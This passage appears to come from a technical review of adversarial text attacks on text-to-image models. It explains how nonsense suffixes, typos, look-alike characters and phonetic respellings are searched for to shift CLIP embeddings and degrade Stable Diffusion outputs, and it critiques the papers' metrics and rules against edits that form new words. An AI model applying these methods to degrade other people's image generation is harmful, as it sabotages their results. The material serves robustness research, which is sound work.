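| Added string | Average CLIPScore | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | |
| Random characters | 0.271 | −0.006 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | −0.022 |
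| Projected gradient descent | 0.226 | −0.051 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | −0.074 |

The row for random characters is the most informative. Adding nonsense to the end of a prompt does almost no harm by itself, so the damage comes from the choice of characters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), blurs this distinction by saying that five "random characters" can significantly alter the picture. Random characters were the control and did not have that effect.

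Greedy search may have performed poorly because of how text is split into tokens. It chooses the first character for its effect when it stands alone, but a second character can merge with it into a different token, and then the reason for choosing the first no longer holds.

Twenty prompts are enough to show that the effect exists. The standard deviation without an attack is 0.022, so chance should move an average over 20 prompts by only about 0.005, even if we count each prompt only once. The drops for the genetic and gradient searches are at least ten times that, while the drop for random characters is about the same size as the noise. The sample is too small to show how often the attack fails, or whether it works as well on long prompts as on short ones.

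### Erasing one object

The targeted version is meant to remove one thing from the picture, such as a young man, and leave the rest. Minimising the similarity of the whole embedding would not single him out, so Zhuang and colleagues first looked for the dimensions that respond to him.

They started with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention "a young man". A pair might be "A dog in the park and a young man" and "A dog in the park". For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the sentence without him ($\bar{s}_i$) from the embedding of the sentence with him ($s_i$):

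$$d_i=f(s_i)-f(\bar{s}_i)$$

Each difference vector also reflects the particular sentence, so one pair is not enough. The method therefore takes a vote over all $n$ pairs. For each dimension $j$, it looks only at whether the difference is positive or negative, and keeps the dimension if a large enough majority agree:

$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\;\big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sign}(d_{i,j})\big|>\epsilon n\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

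Here $\epsilon$ sets how lopsided the vote must be. An invented example with four pairs and three dimensions shows how the vote works:

| Dimension | Signs in the four pairs | Sum | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + | 4 | yes |
| 2 | + − + − | 0 | no |
| 3 | − − − − | −4 | yes |

Mentioning the young man always raises dimension 1 and always lowers dimension 3, so both carry information about him. Dimension 2 depends on the rest of the sentence. The results form a mask $m$ of ones and zeros, and the attack then minimises the similarity over the kept dimensions alone:

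$$\min_{a}\;\cos\big(m\odot f(S),\;m\odot f(S+a)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, which sets every other dimension to zero.

The targeted attack clearly lowered the average score, from 0.229 to 0.186, but a single score can't show that the attack is precise. That requires separate measurements of the object that should vanish and of everything that should stay.

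The attack is also likely to be imprecise, because the search scores only the dimensions that the mask keeps. A string that changes those dimensions can change the others too without a penalty, since the objective has no term for preserving them. The vote also ignores the size of each change, so a dimension that always moves slightly counts as much as one that always moves a lot. And the dimensions that respond to "a young man" presumably respond to other people as well, so erasing him from a picture of a family might also alter his sister.

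### A bicycle, a wall and a robot

In one successful attack by Zhuang and colleagues, the prompt described a bicycle against a wall, and the added characters lowered the CLIPScore from 0.293 to 0.217. They suggest that these characters apparently combined with "wall" to evoke the title of WALL-E, the 2008 animated film about a robot.

This explanation is appealing because it gives meaning to a string that looks meaningless. If it is right, the encoder responded to a name that a human reader would miss, rather than simply breaking down. CLIP learned from captions collected on the internet, where "wall" followed by an "e" may well have meant the robot more often than a typing error.

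But simpler suffixes barely changed the score, so resemblance to the film's title is not enough to produce the effect. The film may explain why the picture shifted toward a robot in particular, but something else about the string must have caused the shift. The other characters may weaken the end tokens' link to the bicycle and let a faint association with the robot take over, though nobody has tested this.

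The case is also a single example, picked after the fact. People easily find explanations for strange pictures, so a fair test would predict which strings work before generating any images. For example, one could collect prompts whose last word is the start of a well-known name and check whether the attack completes the name more often than chance.

### Is a nonsense word a spelling error?

By the usual measure, the edit is large. A space and five characters put the altered prompt at a Levenshtein distance of 6 from the original, whereas the strictest studies allow 1 or 2. It also doesn't look like anything that happens when people type. Zhang and colleagues class it as a word-level change, because it adds a new "word" and leaves the existing ones alone, and they consider so much added noise uncommon in practice. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image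 Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, describe the approach as "adding irrelevant distractions", and they restrict their own attack to mistakes that people make. (They also dispute that the text encoder alone is to blame for such failures.)

The nonsense word is in one respect a fairer test than a typo, because it leaves every original word intact and nobody has to guess what "bsll" was meant to be. A person asked to draw the prompt would draw the red ball and perhaps ask about the odd characters at the end.

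On the other hand, there is some reason for a model to respond to such strings. Real prompts often end in short codes that users want to have an effect, such as "4k" for a sharp picture or "f/1.8" for a blurred background. That would justify a change in style, but not the loss of the bicycle.

It seems best to treat the query-free attack as evidence about the encoder rather than about spelling. It shows that a handful of characters can move the embedding far enough to ruin the picture, and that an attacker can find them without the generator. It provides little evidence about how often an ordinary typo would do the same. Users can also spot a nonsense word more easily than a look-alike letter.

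### CAHS-Attack: the same objective with a different search

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, November 2025) keeps the objective of Zhuang and colleagues but changes the search and the allowed edits. The attack replaces three characters inside the prompt and appends three more. The limit is therefore on characters rather than tokens, and the altered prompt can be at a Levenshtein distance of up to 6 from the original. In one example, "A black bic)cle against brick wall", a bracket replaces the "y".

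They call the attack black-box because it uses neither gradients nor the internals of Stable Diffusion. But it needs a copy of the text encoder, so it is encoder-only in the same sense as its predecessor.

The first stage is a genetic algorithm that keeps exactly three characters replaced. Each mutation either puts a different character in an already altered position or restores one altered position to its original letter and alters a new one. Xia and colleagues left out the usual step of combining two candidates because it tends to produce incoherent text. After each round, the algorithm keeps the prompts whose embeddings are least similar to the original prompt's.

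The best of these prompts go to the second stage, Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each prompt becomes the root of a tree, and each branch adds one character to the end. The search repeats the following steps:

1. Starting at the root, follow the branches with the lowest average similarity so far until they run out.
2. Add a new character there and compute the similarity of the resulting prompt.
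3. Fill any remaining slots at random, several times over, and record the lowest similarity that any completed suffix reaches.
4. Use the result to update the averages along the path back to the root.

Normally the random completions only help estimate which branch is promising. Xia and colleagues also save the best one, because an attacker needs a single working string rather than a branch that is good on average. The final prompt is the one with the lowest similarity from either stage, including the random completions.

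They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two sets of prompts from Du and colleagues, each covering the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The short prompts all read "A photo of" followed by the category. The long ones, generated with ChatGPT, describe the object in a sentence or more. Each evaluation used 50,000 pictures, 50 per category, compared with 200 in the earlier study.

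The baselines were the greedy and genetic versions of the query-free attack, a gradient attack, and ATM, Du and colleagues' white-box attack on whole words. In the table, "text similarity" is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered prompts. Attackers want this to be low.

| Attack | Short: text similarity | Short: CLIPScore | Long: text similarity | Long: CLIPScore |
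|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Query-free, greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| Query-free, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| Gradient | 0.653 | 0.263 | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| ATM | 0.522 | 0.269 | 0.781 | 0.331 |
| CAHS, three appended characters only | 0.622 | 0.259 | 0.799 | 0.323 |
| CAHS, three replaced characters only | 0.234 | 0.163 | 0.388 | 0.256 |
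| CAHS, both | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

CAHS-Attack clearly did the most damage. On short prompts it also raised the FID score from 18.5 to 118.9. The genetic version of the query-free attack raised it only to 31.3.

The results for the separate stages show that this advantage comes mainly from replacing three characters inside the prompt, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in CLIPScore. With appended characters only, tree search does about as well on short prompts as the older genetic search, and neither works on long ones. When Xia and colleagues skipped the tree search and appended "###" to every prompt instead, the score on short prompts was 0.160, compared with 0.149 for the full method. The tree search therefore adds rather little, and damaging the existing words works far better than appending characters.

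That makes the comparison with the rival attacks less fair than it looks. The query-free attack leaves every original word intact, and ATM is designed to protect the name of the object, but CAHS-Attack has no such rule. The short prompts include "ant", "pig" and "eel", and three replacements are enough to erase any of these names. If the altered prompt no longer contains a readable "pig", a picture without a pig is not a mistake. Some altered words, such as "Bic)cle", are still easy to read, but Xia and colleagues did not report how many of their prompts are, and the average combines readable and unreadable prompts.

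Short prompts are also easy to disrupt. Du and colleagues found that even random word changes stopped a classifier from recognising the object for 79.2% of short prompts, compared with 41.4% of long ones. The long prompts are therefore the better test. On them, CAHS-Attack lowered the CLIPScore by about a fifth, compared with almost half on the short prompts. A long description may help the generator recover an object whose name is damaged.

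### How well the first result holds up

Xia and colleagues reran the query-free attack and found a smaller effect. The genetic version had lowered the CLIPScore by 0.074 in the original study of 20 prompts, but in the rerun it lowered the score by 0.022 on short prompts and not at all on long ones. The scores without an attack were almost the same in the two studies (0.277 and 0.279 on short prompts), so a difference in scale is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap could come from the prompts, the search settings, or chance in a small sample.

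However, the rerun has its own problems. On long prompts, all four rival attacks lowered the FID score, which would mean they made the pictures more like real photographs. For ATM on long prompts, Xia and colleagues report an FID of 16.3, whereas Du and colleagues had reported 29.65 and a success rate of 81.2%. The two papers agree on the FID scores without an attack and on ATM with short prompts, so a difference in measurement is unlikely to explain the disagreement. I would not rely much on the rivals' long-prompt results until someone repeats them.

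Encoder-only attacks all rely on the assumption that a large shift in the embedding means a large change in the picture. The table broadly supports this, since the attacks with by far the lowest text similarity also have by far the lowest CLIPScores, but the assumption is unreliable for moderate shifts. On short prompts, ATM moved the embedding further than the query-free genetic attack did (a text similarity of 0.522 compared with 0.600), yet its pictures matched the original prompt better, probably because ATM keeps the object's name. On long prompts, shifts to a similarity of about 0.8 did not noticeably reduce how well the pictures matched the prompt.

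How far the embedding has to move also depends on the image model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, blended the embeddings of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel" in different proportions and generated ten pictures from each blend. Stable Diffusion 2.1 switched from dogs to bagels when the bagel's share was between 35% and 65%, and Dreamlike Photoreal switched between 60% and 75%. Within these ranges, the same blend gave a corgi with one seed and a bagel with another.

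Zhao and colleagues use this to check whether an online service runs the model it advertises. They start with the same objective as the query-free attack, but limit the suffix to eight tokens instead of five characters, which is much looser because one CLIP token can be a whole word. Unlike an encoder-only attacker, they generate images during the search to see when the subject changes, then tune the suffix to stay close to that point. One such prompt made the model Openjourney alternate between blueberries and unrelated portraits, while the other models kept producing blueberries.

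An average CLIPScore can hide this kind of behaviour. It could drop by a few hundredths because every picture got slightly worse, or because a few lost the subject entirely while most stayed correct. The difference matters to a user who generates one picture at a time, and telling the two cases apart requires the share of pictures that still show the object.

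## Typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes that people produce

Gao and colleagues limited the attacker to kinds of error that people make, because almost everyone sometimes mistypes a word but few would end a prompt with five nonsense characters. They expected such errors to keep the prompt's meaning intact. Their attack is black-box, and they tested it mainly on Stable Diffusion.

### Three kinds of error

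The typo rule allows seven operations: deleting, inserting, replacing or repeating a character, swapping characters, adding a space, and changing a letter's case. The glyph rule replaces a character with one that looks similar. The phonetic rule respells a word so that it sounds roughly the same. Gao and colleagues illustrate all three rules with the sentence "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky."

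| Rule | Altered prompt | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky. | 3 |
| Glyph | A rêd ball 0n green grass under a blue sky. | 2 |
| Phonetic | A read ball on green grass under a blue SKY. | 4 |

The edit distances count a change of case as an edit, so "SKY" accounts for three of the four edits in the phonetic example. Those three edits don't affect Stable Diffusion, because CLIP's tokenizer converts the prompt to lowercase. In the main experiment, phonetic changes averaged between five and six edits per prompt, about twice as many as typos. Capitalization changes, which don't reach the encoder, may account for part of that gap.

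The examples also differ in how easily a person would type them by accident. Someone could plausibly type "0n" for "on", since the zero is next to the "o" on most keyboards, but the accent in "rêd" takes some effort to type on an English keyboard.

### Comparing batches of pictures

An attack that judges each edit by one picture can mistake an unlucky seed for a damaging edit. Gao and colleagues instead ask how far the edit shifts the whole distribution of pictures that a prompt can produce. With $p(x\mid S)$ as the distribution of pictures $x$ for prompt $S$, and $\mathcal{D}$ as a measure of the gap between two distributions, the attacker looks for

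$$\max_{S'}\;\mathcal{D}\big(p(x\mid S')\,\|\,p(x\mid S)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(S,S')\le\epsilon$$

Nobody can write down a formula for these distributions, so the attacker estimates the gap between them from $N$ pictures for each prompt, where $N$ is typically 15. Gao and colleagues tried four measures of this gap, and two worked best.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares pictures with each other and ignores the prompt. Let $x_i$ be the pictures from the original prompt, $x'_i$ the pictures from the altered one, and $\kappa$ the cosine similarity between two pictures' embeddings. Then

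$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x'_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)$$

The value is high when the images from the altered prompt resemble each other but not those from the original prompt. The last term doesn't depend on the edit, so the search can ignore it.

With this choice of $\kappa$, and with each embedding scaled to length 1, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two batches' average embeddings, so quite different edits can get the same score. Suppose every original picture has the embedding (1, 0). An edit that moves half the pictures to (0, 1) and leaves the others alone scores 0.5. An edit that moves every picture to the same new embedding, with a similarity of 0.75 to the old one, also scores 0.5. MMD therefore can't distinguish a ball that vanishes half the time from one that looks a bit different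 every time, though a user would probably care which happens.

The other measure is a two-sample t-test, a standard way to check whether two groups have different averages. It starts by scoring every picture against the original prompt with CLIP. If $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{s}'$ are the average scores of the original and altered batches, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ their standard deviations, the usual statistic is

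$$t=\frac{\bar{s}-\bar{s}'}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2)/N}}$$

A drop of four points across 15 pictures gives $t\approx5.5$ if both standard deviations are 2, but only about 1.8 if both are 6, so edits that do damage consistently score higher on the t-test. Edits also score well on it only if they make the pictures match the prompt less closely, whereas a harmless change of background would raise the MMD score.

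The two less successful measures came from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way to quantify the gap between distributions. One of them rewarded edits whose pictures matched the altered prompt better than they matched the original prompt. An attacker can raise that score by moving the text embedding without changing the pictures much, and the measure performed poorly in practice.

Gao and colleagues compared an attack that used a t-test on batches of images with one that scored a single image, to check that the batches were worth the extra computation. On 20 prompts from each of two sources, the t-test attack lowered the CLIPScore further.

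### The search

The search begins by deleting each word in turn, generating a batch of pictures without it, and measuring how far the distribution moves. For the red-ball prompt this takes ten queries, one for each word. "Ball" would probably rank near the top and "a" near the bottom.

The attacker then takes the highest-ranked word, picks a random character in it and applies a random operation from the chosen rule. For "ball", five attempts might give "bal", "blal", "ba ll", "balll" and "bqll". The attacker generates a batch of images for each version and keeps the version with the largest gap from the original. The attacker then moves on to the next word, stopping when the gap passes a set threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

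Each query produces a batch of 15 pictures, so counting queries understates the work. On one set of prompts, typos took an average of 19.43 queries, or about 290 pictures. The prompts in that set averaged 10.41 words, so ranking the words took more than half the queries. The remaining nine or so are enough to try five edits each on fewer than two words.

The attack tries only five random edits out of the many its rules allow, and a more thorough search would probably find more damaging ones. But it targets the word that matters most and keeps the most damaging of the five edits, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of an average typing error.

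A comparison with random edits gives some idea of how much the selection matters. Gao and colleagues altered between 0% and 100% of the words in 50 prompts written by ChatGPT and 50 captions from the SBU Corpus, a collection of captioned photographs. On the ChatGPT prompts, edits selected with MMD or the t-test lowered the CLIPScore more than twice as fast as random edits when the typo or glyph rule altered fewer than half the words. On the SBU captions, random edits still lowered the score less, even when they altered every word. For a given share of altered words in these captions, look-alikes did the most damage, followed by typos and then phonetic respellings.

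### Results on 400 prompts

The main experiment used 100 prompts from each of four sources. ChatGPT wrote one set when asked for basic image prompts. The others came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users; LAION-COCO, a set of machine-written captions; and the SBU Corpus. The table shows results for typo attacks guided by the t-test, with CLIPScore multiplied by 100.

| Source | Score before | Score after | Edits | Queries | Human-judged success |
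|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27.61 | 23.21 | 2.92 | 19.43 | 84.34% |
| DiffusionDB | 29.17 | 22.70 | 2.29 | 17.25 | 76.64% |
| LAION-COCO | 27.54 | 21.73 | 2.08 | 14.77 | 80.21% |
| SBU Corpus | 24.99 | 19.65 | 2.97 | 21.19 | 84.34% |

Two or three edits lowered the score by four to six points. The other rules gave similar results. On the ChatGPT prompts, look-alikes lowered the score to 23.09 with 2.27 edits, and phonetic changes lowered it to 22.67 with 5.38 edits.

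Attacks guided by MMD made fewer edits and did less damage. For typos on the ChatGPT prompts, the score fell only to 24.54, after 1.77 edits. The two attacks stop at different thresholds, so this difference is not evidence that MMD is the weaker measure, and Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the attacks directly.

They also tried to avoid scoring the attack with the same model that guided it. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 for the search and scored the final results with a version that takes larger pictures, 336 pixels wide instead of 224. But according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 336-pixel version is the same model after one more round of training. Their text encoders are also nearly interchangeable. *un²CLIP* (2025), which describes a way to make CLIP capture finer visual detail, reports that the 336-pixel image encoder classified 76.6%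 of ImageNet photographs correctly with its own text encoder and 76.5% with the 224-pixel version's. Stable Diffusion also uses the ViT-L/14 text encoder, so the model under attack, the model that guided the search and the model that scored the results all encode text in much the same way.

### What the human raters judged

The human ratings matter more because of this overlap. Three people rated how well the original and altered prompts' pictures matched the original text. Call these ratings $N_1$ for the original picture and $N_2$ for the altered one. An attack succeeded if $N_1-N_2>1$. If $N_2-N_1>1$, meaning that the misspelled prompt gave a clearly better picture, Gao and colleagues called the attack meaningless and removed the prompt from the count. Each rater's success rate was

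$$\frac{N_c}{N_{\text{total}}-N_u}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of successes and $N_u$ the number of removed prompts. The reported figure is the average over the three raters.

Removing these prompts raises the rate, because the attack backfired on them. If an attack succeeds on 76 of 100 prompts, backfires on 10 and makes little difference on 14, the formula gives 76/90, or 84.4%, rather than 76%.

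Gao and colleagues probably removed some prompts, but they do not report how many. If they had kept all 100 and each rater had judged every one, all the averages would end in .00, .33 or .67, but some, such as 86.16% and 75.51%, do not. They also do not report the rating scale or how often the raters agreed, so it is hard to say how bad a picture had to be for the attack to count as a success.

The human ratings don't follow the CLIPScore very closely. In the table, DiffusionDB prompts lost the most points (6.47) but had the lowest success rate, while ChatGPT prompts lost the fewest (4.40) and tied for the highest. The mismatch is larger for phonetic changes. On the ChatGPT prompts, the MMD version lowered the score by only 1.53 points, but the raters still judged 80.02% of its attacks successful. The t-test version lowered the score by 4.94 points, and the raters judged 86.16% of its attacks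 successful.

CLIPScore may miss errors that people notice, as it is known to do with colours and numbers of objects. Or the raters may have marked down many pictures that were no worse than Stable Diffusion's ordinary failures. To help separate these explanations, the same raters could compare two pictures made from the same correctly spelled prompt with different seeds. The share of these pairs that they counted as successful attacks would show how much of the 80% to subtract.

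Gao and colleagues show example pictures from attacks on DALL-E 2 with both measures, which establish that such failures occur on a second model. They report no success rates for it, so how often the attacks work is unclear.

### Encoder or diffusion process?

Zhuang and colleagues attributed the weakness of text-to-image models to the text encoder. Gao and colleagues argued that their attack also misleads the diffusion process, which turns noise into a picture. To test this, they compared it with two attacks with narrower aims.

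The encoder attack made the CLIP embedding of the altered prompt as different as possible from that of the original, without considering the pictures. The diffusion attack did roughly the opposite. With $g$ as CLIP's text encoder and $h$ as its image encoder, it maximised

$$\Big[\alpha\,g(S')-\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(x'_i)\Big]^{\top}g(S)$$

The first term rewards edits that keep the text embedding close to the original, and the second rewards edits whose images match the original prompt poorly. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms.

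Gao and colleagues altered up to 80% of the words, plotted the average CLIPScore of the pictures against the average similarity of the texts, and fitted a line for each attack. For typos on ChatGPT prompts, each one-point drop in text similarity went with a drop in CLIPScore of 0.21 points under the encoder attack and 0.46 points under the diffusion attack. The slopes for their main attacks fell between these two, and they concluded that the main attacks mislead both the text encoder and the diffusion model.

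Their description of the slopes contains errors. At one point they say that the encoder attack has the steepest line, and they give the largest gap between slopes as 0.15, although 0.46 and 0.21 differ by 0.25. Their conclusion makes sense only with the slopes given above.

The test is still consistent with the view that the encoder is the underlying cause of the problem. If the encoder gave "rde" the same vectors as "red", the misspelling could not change the picture, whatever the attacker was trying to maximise.

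The slopes also differ because the two attacks select different edits. For example, one edit to a prompt might lower text similarity by 30 points and the CLIPScore by 6, a ratio of 0.2, while another lowers them by 10 and 5, a ratio of 0.5. The encoder attack picks the first edit because it moves the text embedding further. The diffusion attack may well pick the second, because its formula penalises movement in the text embedding. The two attacks then produce different slopes on the same model, even though both edits degrade the image through the encoder.

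Text similarity uses only the pooled embedding, so it can miss changes to the vectors of individual words. An apparent attack on the diffusion process could therefore partly be an attack on these unmeasured encoder outputs.

It is less clear how much the score misses. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) studied 458 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a picture from its training data. The study set groups of vectors to zero and measured how similar the results were to the usual picture, on a scale where about 0.5 means a close match. Similarity was 0.42 without the word vectors and 0.04 without the end-token and padding vectors. Memorised pictures are a special case, but *Padding Tone* (2025), a study of how image generators use padding, found a similar pattern in two other models. Pictures that SDXL made from the end-token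 vector alone had an average CLIPScore of 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the full sequence. For Stable Diffusion 2, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33.

The pooled embedding therefore probably captures most of what determines the subject of the picture, but it is less reliable for details. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that the end token determines the overall shape, while the vectors of individual words can still convey attributes such as colour. A misspelling of "red" might then change the colour of the ball more than the text similarity suggests.

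The slopes show that equally large shifts in the text embedding can damage the picture by different amounts, depending on their direction. An attacker who runs the generator can find the more damaging shifts. The generator also affects the result, as the blends of corgi and bagel showed. It seems that the encoder determines how far a typo moves the embedding, and the generator determines how that movement changes the picture.

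A more direct way to test the encoder's role is to replace it without changing the generator. Struppek and colleagues did this for look-alikes, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues later did it for misspellings. Most later researchers have kept the view that Gao and colleagues dispute. *ProTIP* (2024), which presents a method for verifying models' behavior under random edits, even cites studies of human error as evidence of "weak text encoders".

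### Whether people make these errors, and whether the meaning survives

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a generator that imitates human typing errors more closely than random character edits do. It replaces a letter only with one on a neighbouring key, gives long words more errors, and places errors more often in the middle or at the end of a word. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. By that rule, typing "rde" for "red" is an unlikely slip, since the left hand types both "e" and "d".

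Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether the errors in a sentence looked natural. English raters accepted an average of 10.00 out of 15 sentences with the realistic typos, but only 4.79 when the program ignored the keyboard layout. Language models also performed better on the realistic typos, possibly because their training data contained similar ones. CLIP was trained on internet captions, which presumably contain many common misspellings, so it may have the same advantage. If so, tests with random edits overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors.

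A human-like error can still change the meaning of a prompt. In the phonetic example, "red" becomes "read", which is another English word. Most readers would work out what "a read ball" was meant to be, but the prompt no longer names a colour. Writing "bell" for "ball" is just as human an error, and the prompt then names a different object.

The search makes such cases more likely. It first targets the words whose deletion changes the picture most, and among five attempts it keeps the one that does the most damage. If one of the five happens to spell "bell" and the model draws bells, the search may well keep that attempt. The raters would then count it as a success, because they compared the pictures only with the original text and were not asked whether the altered prompt still described a ball.

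More broadly, Zhang and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues altered keywords such as "astronaut" and "horse", which might be expected to change the picture. They would prefer small edits to less important words, such as a zero for an "O" or "helloo" for "hello".

The objection to editing nouns is too broad, because people mistype nouns as well as prepositions, and a reader has little trouble with "astronuat". A model that fails on it has a real fault, which users will notice more than a fault with "under". The objection does hold for edits that produce a different word or make the original unreadable, which can happen easily with two or three edits to a short noun. A rule against edits that produce another English word would exclude "read" and "bell" but still allow "rde".

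## Keeping the meaning: rules that forbid new words and unreadable edits

Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs*, introduced such a rule for image generators. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make a picture in one pass instead of removing noise over dozens of steps. These generators also rely on a text encoder, so misspellings can mislead them. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025), Chanakya and colleagues found that changing one character can turn a word into another, and that the generator then draws the new object, so they forbade edits that make a new English word appear.

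### Edits that name a different object

Abad Rocamora and colleagues adopted the rule and tested what happens without it. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder they had trained to resist misspellings, then used Charmer, a search-based attack, to change two characters in each COCO caption. They looked for problems in the altered captions and the images. The table shows the relevant parts of five captions.

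| Original | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| grizzly bear … grass | grizzly beer … brass | !rizzly bear … grads |
| A stop sign is mounted upside-down | A shop sign is mounted up!ide-down | A scop sign is mountedaupside-down |
| Three teddy bears … together | Tree teddy beans … together | 8hree teddy bears … toge,ther |
| bananas sitting … a wooden table | bandanas sitting … aawooden table | bananas sitti-g … a woodenitable |
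| a surf board on a wave | a smurf board on a pave | a smurf board on a waze |

Most of the edits in the middle column are not valid attacks, for the same reason that changing "ball" to "bell" is not. A model that draws a drink for "grizzly beer" has followed the prompt, but CLIPScore penalises the image just as it would if the model had drawn a lizard. Counting these edits as successful attacks makes the attack look stronger and the encoder weaker than they are. The rule also matters in training, because an encoder that learns to treat "beer" as "bear" can no longer distinguish the two words.

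Short words are especially likely to become other words when edited. With lower-case letters alone, a single edit can turn "ball" into 229 different strings, and at least 20 of them are English words, including "bell", "bull", "wall" and "balm". A single edit to a long word such as "refrigerator" almost never produces another word. Many of the objects people ask for have short names, which makes it harder for attackers to follow a rule against new words.

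The five examples don't show how common the problem is, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues give no count. They also used an encoder trained to resist misspellings, which may have made the problem more common. Such an encoder should give "bexr" nearly the same vector as "bear", which leaves real words such as "beer" among the most damaging edits. With the original encoder, nonsense works well enough that the attack may produce real words less often.

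### The rule as a word count

To apply the rule, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the English dictionary in NLTK, a free toolkit for processing text. If $w(S)$ is the number of English words in a prompt $S$, their printed algorithm accepts an edit that produces $S'$ only if

$$w(S')<w(S)$$

The word count is meant to detect genuine misspellings, which turn an English word into a non-word. After "bear" is changed to "beer", the first caption still has 12 English words, so the algorithm rejects the edit. The algorithm accepts changing "surf" to "smurf" in the last caption because "smurf" is not in the dictionary, so the count falls from nine to eight.

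A new word can appear even when the count falls. If an attacker deletes the space in "sun flower", two words become one, so the algorithm accepts "sunflower" even though the original prompt did not contain that word. This example is not in the study and comes from working through the printed algorithm by hand. The change is harmless, since most readers would take "sun flower" to mean a sunflower, but the same deletion turns "a green house" into "a greenhouse", which is a different building.

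Elsewhere in the same study, Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the rule of Chanakya and colleagues as a direct check for English words that were absent from the original. With $V(S)$ as the set of English words in $S$, that check is

$$V(S')\subseteq V(S)$$

The two versions often give different results. The next table shows the results of applying both by hand, assuming that the dictionary contains every correctly spelled word except "smurf" and that none of the new words appears elsewhere in the prompt.

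| Edit | English words | Word count | New-word check |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear → beer | 1 → 1 | rejects | rejects |
| surf → smurf | 1 → 0 | accepts | accepts |
| ball → bsll | 1 → 0 | accepts | accepts |
| green house → greenhouse | 2 → 1 | accepts | rejects |
| bsll → bsxl, as a second edit | 0 → 0 | rejects | accepts |
| grass → grass, (with a comma) | 1 → 1 | rejects | accepts |
| football → foot ball | 1 → 2 | rejects | rejects |

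The word-count rule is looser about joined words and stricter about most other edits. It rejects a stray comma after a word, even though the comma can affect the encoder and changes nothing for the reader. It would also reject the nonsense suffixes of Zhuang and colleagues, because they leave every original word in place. It usually prevents the attacker from editing a broken word again, since changing a string that is no longer a word can't lower the count further.

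The algorithm runs after every single-character edit because checking only the finished prompt can miss a new word. Suppose an attacker changes "grass" to "grxss" and "bear" to "beer". Together, the edits lower the count from 12 to 11, so a final check would accept both, while checking each edit separately catches "beer".

### Words the dictionary lacks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "smurf" and "grads" get past the rule. Another of their examples made under the rule changes "Three teddy bears" to "Thr e teddy sears". The dictionary presumably lacks "sears", although it is an English verb form and the name of an American store chain.

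The picture depends on whether the encoder has learned a word. CLIP's training captions surely mention Smurfs, so a model can reasonably respond to "smurf board" by drawing a small blue figure on a board. Brand names, film characters and slang create the same problem. A larger word list would help, and checking words against CLIP's own vocabulary might too, because its tokenizer tends to keep common names whole.

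The rule can also be too strict. Many people write "desert" when they mean "dessert", and readers would still understand "a chocolate desert on a plate". Both versions of the rule reject this edit because "desert" is a word. If the typo changes the encoding enough that the model draws dunes, real users will run into that failure, but an attack that obeys the rule will never find it.

### Rules about keys, letters and word length

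Attacks on text classifiers have mostly used other restrictions, meant to keep each altered word recognisable. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) lets the attacker swap, drop or add letters, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker must not change a word's first or last letter, or edit very common words or words of fewer than four characters. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows one single-character typo per word, which permits as many as ten edits in the red-ball prompt.

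The table compares these rules. The middle column shows edits that each rule allows when used alone, although they create a different word.

| Rule | Edit that it blocks | New word that it allows | Realistic error that it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace letters only with keyboard neighbours | bear → beer | grass → brass | "independant" |
| Keep the first and last letters | grass → brass | stop → shop | "unde" for "under" |
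| Leave words under four characters alone | red → rod | ball → bell | "teh" for "the" |
| Edit each word only once | bear → deer | bear → beer | "blal" for "ball", if a swap counts as two edits |
| Use only lower-case letters | grizzly → !rizzly | bananas → bandanas | "redball" for "red ball" |

The keyboard rule limits edits to typos that a slipping finger would produce. It happens to block "beer" because "a" and "e" are not neighbours on an English keyboard, but it allows swaps between "g" and "b", which are. It also doesn't cover misspellings by people who don't know how a word is spelled, such as "independant", which Gao and colleagues cover with their phonetic rule.

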